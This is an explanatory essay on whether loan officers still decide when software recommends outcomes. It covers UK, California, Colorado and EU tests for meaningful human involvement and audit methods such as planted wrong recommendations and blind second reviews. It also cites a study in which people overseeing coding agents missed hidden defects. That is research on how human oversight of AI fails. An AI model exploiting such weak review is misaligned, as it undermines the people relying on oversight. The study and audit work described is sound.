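| Second officer for disagreements | Anchoring and fear of blame | Accuracy: *Beyond AI advice* supports separate judgments; less fear: judgment |
| Equal buttons and random justifications | Fear of blame | Judgment |
| Two practice loans a day | Loss of skill | Experiments on learning; the number is a judgment |

This design is slow. Suppose each reading takes 14 minutes, including two for recording the decision and checking the evidence. If 26% of files need a second reading, each loan takes an average of 17.6 minutes of officers' time. After 24 minutes of practice and an eight-minute justification, an officer has 388 minutes left in the day, enough to decide about 22 loans, compared with 35 without software.

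The lender should therefore use this screen only where an officer is likely to know or notice something the system doesn't, such as on loans to new businesses or files with late documents. It should add a few files at random to catch unexpected problems. If 120 applications arrive for each officer, that leaves 98. To handle those, the lender has to hire more officers or, where the law allows, let the software decide in the lender's own name. If it just put an officer's name on them, the officer would again be approving recommendations without making the decisions.

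Nobody has tested all these parts together, and they could interfere with each other. The evidence list might lead officers to put less thought into their first answer because they know help is coming. A manager might also be tempted to use the record of first answers to score officers on how often they agree with the system. Officers would then try to guess the recommendation they can't see.

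## What does the law count as human involvement?

The lender can let software decide the remaining 98 applications if the law allows it. The UK, California, Colorado and the European Union all permit automated lending in some form, but they give applicants extra rights, such as an explanation or a human review. In most of these places, a lender avoids the duties that come with these rights if a person really makes the decision, so lawmakers and regulators have had to define how much that person must do.

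These laws protect individuals, so a manufacturer can let software choose among box suppliers that are companies without anyone having to review the choice. A loan to an incorporated bakery would also mostly fall outside these laws, unless the lender assessed the owner personally. Suppose instead that the bakery's owner is a sole trader who borrows in their own name.

### The United Kingdom

The UK used to share the EU's general restriction on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, firms may automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as refusing credit usually does.

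The new rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It also let ministers declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

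The ICO interprets human involvement in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The person should review the decision while the outcome can still change, and have the ability, discretion and authority to change it. They should understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. This has to happen for every decision before the firm applies it. Spot checks don't count, because nobody is involved in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either.

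In one of the ICO's examples of a human decision, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. In one of its examples of an automated decision, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer objects.

The test applies to each decision separately. Of the 120 loan decisions the officer makes in a day, the 27 where the officer read the file properly would count as human, and the other 93 would probably count as automated. The lender would have to tell those 93 applicants about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The lender may not know which 93 they are, so it would be safest to offer these safeguards to every applicant.

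The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, and on 13 November the ICO still described the guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code of practice is further off. The ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Firms seem to need the help. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement, and many of the employers the ICO spoke to about recruitment had misjudged their own tools.

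### California

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

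If the officer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the loan. Otherwise the lender must notify applicants in advance, let them opt out and explain the system's role if they ask. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such systems must comply from 1 January 2027.

During drafting, some commenters objected that a firm could escape the rules by adding a person who defers to the machine. They wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published responses to comments, that this was unnecessary because analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". It added that a business can't exempt itself from the rules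 by self-certifying.

By that reasoning, the officer who glances at 93 files isn't involved in those decisions. The agency's standard is sensible, but it depends on somebody checking, because the lender is the first to judge whether its officers analyse anything and has a reason to be generous. Other commenters said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

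California's privacy law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds. It also excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, so most personal loans are exempt. But the federal law protects only people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes, so a sole trader's business loan is probably still covered by California's law.

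### Colorado

Colorado's law and California's duties take effect on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls their thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a decision about lending, employment, housing, insurance or several other matters. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking, recommending or constraining. The law can therefore apply even when an officer reads the whole file and makes the decision.

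This broad trigger fits the evidence on shortlists and defaults better than a test based only on the final approval. But lawmakers excluded tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Summaries can also change what a reader notices.

How much influence is material is still unsettled. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards. Both presume that an output was influential if the decision-maker saw it, or software used it to screen what they saw, and the outcome matched it. They differ in what counts as minimal and in how a firm can rebut the presumption:

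| | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a minimal factor if | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It wasn't a substantial factor |
| Evidence that helps the firm | The officer recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw it or decided against it | The officer independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

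Suppose the weighing officer sees a recommendation to refuse the bakery, reads the file and refuses. The lender would have a good case under the second standard and a weaker one under the first. The first standard is closer to the recommendation test and the second to the evidence test, though neither standard involves changing anything to see how the officer would react. The first standard seems better suited to cases of anchoring, because an officer can read a borderline file carefully, find support for refusal in it, and still have refused only because the system suggested it. But under that standard the lender would also have to meet the law's duties for refusals that the officer would have made anyway.

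The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wanted the law to apply more narrowly, with a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside it if a person keeps full authority over the decision. That would exempt both the fearful officer's loans and the weighing officer's, since both officers have full authority on paper.

If the law applies and the lender refuses the loan, the lender has 30 days to tell the owner what role the software played and how to get more information, correct wrong data and request a human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require firms to describe what any human reviewer did, so the lender would have to explain the officer's role in writing. But lenders that already send a federal credit notice would only have to add the information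 about the system and the applicant's rights, so the bakery's owner might never get that explanation.

For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must meet five conditions:

- They have authority to approve, modify or override the decision.
- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- They have training for the review.
- They don't default to the system's output.
- They have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and types of input, and the main factors behind it.

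Here human involvement is a remedy that the applicant can request after a refusal. This takes much less time than reviewing every application. If an officer's 120 applications led to 36 refusals and nine of those applicants asked for a review, reading their files would take 108 minutes, compared with 24 hours for all 120. The applicants might also supply information the system didn't have, like the letter about the hotel. But many people with good grounds won't ask, and the lender owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that a busy firm could interpret loosely.

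Several industries have exemptions. Insurers subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the law doesn't apply to health plans and healthcare providers covered by federal health privacy law, so the disputed denials at UnitedHealth and Cigna would mostly fall outside it. The law still covers hiring in both industries. Banks have no general exemption, and Colorado's law covers some data that California's rules exempt, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out in *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026).

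The attorney general published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, when the rules still weren't final. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this left firms too little time, and asked for a narrower presumption. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw notes that the statement isn't binding. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Firms normally get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

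Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended. But the new law has replaced the one xAI challenged, and the attorney general is still preparing for January, so a firm would be unwise to rely on the suspension.

### The European Union

Europe's rules are the oldest. In 1978 France barred its courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, and the EU later applied the idea more broadly. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can also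 demand human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

The Court of Justice extended the article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau calculated scores and sold them to lenders, which made the lending decisions. This could have left applicants unprotected, because the bureau could say it decided nothing and the lender could say a person had decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

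A process can therefore count as automated even if an officer makes the final decision. If our lender bought its scores from a bureau and its officers nearly always followed them, the bureau would be making automated decisions about the applicants. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a lender that produces its own scores, because the case involved two companies.

Courts have also looked at what reviewers do. Uber told judges in Amsterdam that its risk staff investigated suspected fraud before deactivating drivers' accounts, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. A firm that relies on human review should therefore be ready to prove what its reviewers did.

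In a later case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and in some permanent deactivations over ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

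Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Firms that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

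Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. It wouldn't help an officer who accepts recommendations to save effort, like the one in Holstein and colleagues' model.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further for people who work through apps such as Uber's. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive also protects the staff who oversee the system from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding automated decisions. Of these laws, only this one directly addresses the fearful officer's problem, but it doesn't apply to lending.

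### The tests compared

| | UK draft guidance | California | Colorado's review on request | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override | To disregard or override the output |
| Evidence | Relevant data behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Relevant primary evidence | No separate requirement to read the file |
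| Knowledge | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Training, and information about limits and main factors | The system's abilities and limits |
| Resisting the recommendation | Involvement must be active | Covered only by the duty to analyse | Must not default to the output | Must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect, every time | When making the decision | After a refusal, on request | While the system is in use |
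| What the firm gains by complying | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | It fulfils a duty | It fulfils a duty |

The last row probably affects firms' behaviour the most. In the UK and California, a firm that involves a person properly avoids a set of duties, which gives it a reason to review decisions carefully, but also a reason to pretend that it does. Colorado removes most of the reward for pretending, because a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt the firm from any duties. But it also gives the firm less reason to pay for careful review, because an officer who reads every file after seeing the recommendation may not save the firm any paperwork.

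### The bakery's loan under each law

Suppose the lender operates in all four places and refuses the bakery. The result depends on how the officer reached the decision.

| How the lender refuses the loan | UK | California | Colorado | EU, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weighing officer considers the file and the recommendation | Human | Human | Probably covered | Probably human |
| The deferring officer confirms without reading the file | Automated | Automated | Covered | Automated |
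| The fearful officer reads the file, disagrees and confirms | Human on paper | Human on paper | Covered | Unclear |
| The software decides and the officer audits a sample | Automated | Automated | Covered | Automated |
| The officer decides on the redesigned screen, before seeing a recommendation | Human | Human | Possibly not covered | Probably human |

The deferring officer does badly under all four, even though they chose to defer for good reasons. That seems fair, because these laws exist to protect the applicant. The bakery owner's file goes unread whether the officer defers thoughtfully or out of laziness. If deferring is a good policy, the lender can adopt it openly, let the software decide and give applicants the rights that go with an automated decision.

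The fearful officer shows the opposite gap. This officer has training, authority and a full view of the evidence but is too afraid to act on it. A regulator could argue that such an officer has no real discretion, but the lender's files would show a trained employee who spent 12 minutes on the application. Colorado's condition that the reviewer not default to the system's output comes closest to covering this case, but the regulator would have to prove that the officer defaulted.

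In Colorado, the redesigned screen provides the kind of evidence the first draft standard accepts, because the officer records a judgment first. But when the officer and the system disagree, the file goes to a second officer. The system's output has then changed how the lender makes the decision, even though neither officer saw it. The law's definition of influence includes "meaningfully altering" that process, so a cautious lender would still send the notices.

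### Do these rules ask for the impossible?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that the approach is mistaken for two reasons. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They don't reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, and they often override it when it is right. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm too unreliable to use alone by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that person gets the blame when something goes wrong.

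The evidence on overrides, including Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, supports the first point fairly well. The conditions in the table can't fix this because they cover what reviewers have, such as authority and training, and what they look at. A reviewer could meet all five of Colorado's conditions and still do no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to reject.

One reply to Green is that the rules set minimum conditions for human oversight without assuming people are good at it. A firm that doesn't meet those conditions has to treat its decisions as automated. California's agency took roughly this position. This only partly answers Green, because firms that meet the conditions don't have to treat their decisions as automated even if their reviewers catch no mistakes.

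Another reply is that catching errors isn't a reviewer's only job. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) distinguish several roles for a reviewer, including treating those affected with dignity and giving them someone to hold accountable. They think lawmakers should specify which role they want and design the rules for it. As with dismissals, these benefits depend on a real hearing, so this reply is a better defense of Colorado's review on request than of an officer who confirms refusals without hearing from the applicant.

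Green also criticizes particular uses of oversight rather than human involvement in general. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public should then be able to review that justification and approve or reject it before the agency goes ahead. The first step would work for both governments and lenders, but the second suits a government better because lenders don't normally seek public approval for their credit models.

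None of the four tests expressly requires a firm to measure how often its reviewers correct the system's mistakes or introduce new ones. The ICO's draft comes closest in one respect, because it tells firms to record how a person was involved in each decision. For the bakery, such a record might show that the officer opened the bank statements, spent 12 minutes on the file and had the authority to approve the loan, but it wouldn't show whether better bank statements would have led to a different answer.

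## How can a firm test whether its reviewers still decide?

The easiest figure for the lender to collect is the agreement rate, the share of the system's recommendations that officers accept, because the software already logs every decision. But an officer who weighs every file can have the same agreement rate as one who opens none. To tell them apart, the lender has to see what officers do when the recommendation is wrong or missing.

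### The agreement rate

Suppose the system is right on 95% of applications, an officer working alone would be right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With only two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

An officer who accepts 98% of the recommendations is therefore probably deferring on many files. Some extra agreement is sensible, because the system is more accurate than the officer and a good officer would sometimes change their mind after seeing its answer.

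An officer who still decides every file could also agree with the system 98% of the time. This month's applications might be easy. If the officer and the system were each right on 99% of them, they would agree on 98% even if the officer never saw a recommendation. The officer and the system might also make the same mistakes. If each was right on 95% of files and they shared four of every five mistakes, they would again agree on 98%. But shared mistakes can't fully explain that agreement if the officer's unaided accuracy really is 90%, because the officer would then be wrong on at least 5% of files that a 95%-accurate system gets right.

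According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, an April 2019 ICO blog post told firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) repeats the warning and tells firms to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject recommendations. Written reasons help, but a loan officer can type "healthy cash flow" on any approval without opening the bank statements.

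### Planting wrong recommendations

A stronger test is to slip some wrong recommendations into the officers' normal work and count how many they catch. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, includes three steps that suit loans well: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known change. The lender's audit team could proceed like this:

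1. Choose 80 closed applications and have experienced officers judge each one without AI. Keep only those on which they agree. (Whether the borrower repaid is a poor guide, because a sensible loan can still go bad.)
2. Replace the names and other identifying details.
3. Attach the wrong recommendation to 40 files and the right one to the other 40.
4. Check that each file contains what an officer would need to see the mistake.
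5. Mix the files into the normal queue over several weeks, and stop any letter or payment from going out.

The fourth step matters because an officer can't be blamed for missing something that wasn't there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models as reviewers, followed the same rule by always including in its evidence the customer review that exposed the bad recommendation.

Say the officers produce these results:

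| | 40 wrong recommendations | 40 right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides | 12 | 2 |
| Officer accepts | 28 | 38 |

The catch rate is 12/40, or 30%. With so few files, chance could have moved it a good deal. The usual 95% confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.30 ± 0.14

or 16% to 44%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 18% to 45%. Either way, the lender can be fairly confident that its officers miss more than half of such mistakes.

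The caseload alone could explain this. An officer who has time to read only 27 of 120 files, and who catches every mistake in those and none in the rest, would have a catch rate of 22.5%.

The audit is much less informative about individuals. If ten officers each received four wrong recommendations, an officer who caught only one could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 5% to 70%, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone over that result.

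The right-hand column matters as much as the left. If officers had also overridden 12 of the 40 right recommendations, their catch rate would still be 30%, but they would have shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. Even the 5% in the table is too high for this system, because in 1,000 ordinary files, officers with these rates would correct 15 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly override about 48 right recommendations.

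### Changing the recommendation or the file

Attaching a different recommendation to an unchanged file is the recommendation test. For the evidence test, the lender leaves the recommendation alone and changes the file, for instance by adding the letter about the bakery's bankrupt customer. It can run both by preparing four versions of each file and giving each version to a different officer. The approval rates might look like this:

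| | System recommends approval | System recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 95% | 55% |
| File with the letter | 75% | 15% |

The letter lowers approvals by 20 points in one column and 40 in the other, an average of 30. Changing the recommendation lowers them by 40 points in one row and 60 in the other, an average of 50. These officers respond to the evidence, but more to the system's recommendation. If they all deferred completely, the two rows would be identical.

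### Withholding the recommendation

The lender can run a gentler version of the recommendation test on live applications by hiding the recommendation on a random sample. Suppose officers match the system on 98% of the files where they see its recommendation, but on only 86% of 500 files where they don't. The gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about three. Because the sample is random, its files should be about as easy as the rest, and officers' own judgment should lead them to the system's mistakes about as often. Neither easy files nor shared mistakes can explain the gap, so seeing the recommendation must have changed what officers did.

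The AI's recommendation might have changed the officers' decisions by persuading them or by letting them skip reading the applications. Withholding the recommendation can't show which of these happened, or whether the change was for the better. If the system is more accurate than the officers, withholding also means slightly worse decisions for the applicants in the sample.

The lender can avoid that by showing the recommendation only after the officer has entered an answer, as the redesigned screen does. The lender can then calculate each officer's weight of advice, the measure from anchoring research that is 0 when the officer ignores the advice and 1 when the officer adopts it completely.

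If an officer first puts the bakery's risk of default at 35%, sees the system's estimate of 15% and settles on 20%, the officer has given the system's estimate a weight of (20 − 35)/(15 − 35), or 0.75. This is a graded version of the recommendation test. A weight of 0.75 may be reasonable if the system is good, so the lender should compare the weights officers give to right advice and to planted wrong advice. If officers give both a weight of 0.75, they aren't using the file to tell right advice from wrong.

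The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who starts at 19%, sees advice of 20% and ends at 22% gets a weight of 3, so it is better to leave such files out.

Recording the first answer also helps a firm tell fearful officers from deferring ones, which the two tests can't do. A fearful officer may correctly enter "refuse", then switch after seeing a planted "approve". An officer who does this repeatedly may just be easy to persuade, but a manager should at least ask what would have happened if the officer had stood by the first answer.

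### A second officer, and a clock

The lender can also have a second officer decide the same application without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's answer. This approximates the recommendation test by using the second officer's decision to estimate what the first would have decided unaided. If the first officer agrees with the system on 98% of files and the second on 86%, the first is probably following the recommendations. Officers differ anyway, so the lender should also check how often two officers agree when neither has seen the recommendation.

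*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar check at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police. Normally, a second firearms examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. When managers hid them in 40 cases, the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight. They settled all eight by discussion. There is no comparable figure for ordinary checks, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements an ordinary check would have missed.

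The easiest check is to compare the time officers spend on each case with its difficulty. The lender needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the officer's own speed, such as the number of pages or how often a second officer, reviewing the case blind, disagrees. An officer who spends a minute on both a six-page file and a sixty-page one is probably reading neither. Review time doesn't directly show whether an officer passes either test of choice, but an officer who never opens the bank statements can't respond to a change in them.

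Long review times prove much less than short ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that were writing code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A loan officer could likewise spend 12 minutes opening every document in a file and never compare the two income figures that don't match.

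### Audits in laboratories, airports and child protection

The Houston laboratory also runs one of the best-documented programmes of planted cases. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 made-up cases, such as blood samples with a known alcohol level. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

The perfect score is slightly too high. In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box for requesting fingerprints, but the case still counted as satisfactory because they had identified the right drug. The laboratory added another check afterwards, so the audit was useful even though nobody officially failed it.

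Airport security uses planted tests on a much larger scale. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), while earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

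Neither programme tests deference to AI, because the analysts and screeners had no recommendation to follow. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a better comparison. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool introduced in 2016 gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. The fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether staff noticed.

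Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given the label by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Staff were clearly not just following the score. The second comparison is close to the evidence test, because the displayed scores were similar while the facts behind them differed.

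"Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have displayed, and even a correctly calculated score doesn't establish whether a child is in danger. But the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. More than half of the investigated families in that range whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. A lender that hires officers after installing its software can't count on them having learned the job without it.

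### Keeping tests away from real applicants

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial that deliberately showed staff wrong scores would have been unethical. A lender faces a milder version of this problem. If it attaches a false "refuse" to the bakery's live application and the officer misses the error, the bakery may lose the loan because of a test.

Closed or invented files avoid this, but they can still get mixed into real data. The Houston laboratory invented names, addresses and driving licence numbers, and limited its fingerprint tests to cases that examiners would search only in a local database, so the test prints wouldn't reach state or federal records. A lender would have to keep its invented applicants away from credit bureaus and out of its model's training data. Real applicants also wait a little longer while officers read the planted files, which is a good reason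 to plant no more than necessary.

The ICO doesn't require planted tests. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option to consider. On the same page, the ICO does expect firms to document their sampling method and sample size, log overrides with reasons, and give reviewers manageable caseloads.

### When staff spot the test

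*Blind testing in firearms* points out that people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their scores. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples they thought were real casework than on samples they knew were tests.

Test cases are hard to disguise. Houston's analysts spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. At the European airport, professional screeners judged that 34% of the planted images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

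A loan officer might discover that an application is a test by trying to phone the applicant, who doesn't exist. The lender could tell staff that it runs tests without saying when, and exclude from the catch rate any application that an officer reports as a test. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This helps the laboratory disguise its tests better, but it has also made analysts hyperaware of the programme, so some may now be looking for tests while they work.

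Tests can also change the skill they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared on only one screen in ten. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a T. But in a further experiment with two kinds of target, the extra screens mainly helped students find the kind that appeared in them more often.

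If the lender plants only forged bank statements, its officers may become good at catching forgeries while still missing overstated sales. The catch rate would rise and make the whole review look better than it is. The lender should therefore vary the planted mistakes and base some on real ones it discovered later.

### Override quotas

Requiring more overrides can make a 98% agreement rate look better while adding mistakes. Under a 5% quota, an officer who reviews 120 files a day has to override six. If the officer picks them at random and the system is right 95% of the time, about six of the 120 overrides made over 20 working days would correct a mistake, and the other 114 would give applicants the wrong answer.

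Real officers would probably choose better than that, but they would also choose files on which a mistake is unlikely to get them into trouble, such as small loans they can refuse unnoticed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. A manager could read ten overrides and ten acceptances a month, which would also help identify an officer who has good reason to accept everything because the files are easy.

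### Repair the review or admit the decision is automated

If officers catch only 30% of planted mistakes, the lender first needs to know why. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing how reviewers perform under neutral conditions with how they perform when explicitly told to audit. The lender could give its officers 40 more wrong recommendations, mixed with right ones, and tell them that some are wrong. If they now catch 32, they can find the mistakes but normally don't look, or don't dare to act. The remedy is then to lower caseloads and stop penalizing overrides. If they catch only 14, they probably lack skill or information, so extra time alone won't help much.

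Training may help in that case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that it include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Afterwards the lender should repeat the audit with different files. With 40 wrong recommendations in each audit, a rise from 30% to 60% would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise to 40% could easily be.

Fixing the review process can be expensive. Reading all 120 files takes 24 hours, so the lender would need between three and four times as many officers as it has now. If the second audit shows that the officers still change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, the lender would be paying for reviews that make its decisions worse.

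A firm whose reviewers no longer decide can either strengthen their review or accept that the software decides. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO tells firms whose monitoring results fall outside their targets to consider temporarily increasing human scrutiny, or making sure they have a lawful basis and safeguards for automated decisions. In its 2026 report on recruitment, it tells employers that they must either apply the safeguards or make human involvement meaningful in each decision about each candidate.

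The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that letting applicants appeal doesn't turn the original decision into a human one. The lender can still fix its officers' review of loans to new businesses, where officers often have information the system lacks, and automate routine renewals where the law allows it.

The lender also has to deal with the applicants it has already refused. If officers were rubber-stamping refusals last year, those applicants may have been entitled to safeguards that nobody offered them. The lender could write to them and offer a proper review, starting with those whose refusals officers confirmed in under a minute.

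Firms have a reason not to test their reviewers, because an audit can produce written evidence that they have been breaking the law. Regulators could weaken that incentive by being more lenient with a firm that finds and fixes a failing review process than with one that never tested. The ICO's warning already gives firms some reason to test, because a lender with a 98% agreement rate and no tests would struggle to show that its officers had assessed the AI's recommendations.
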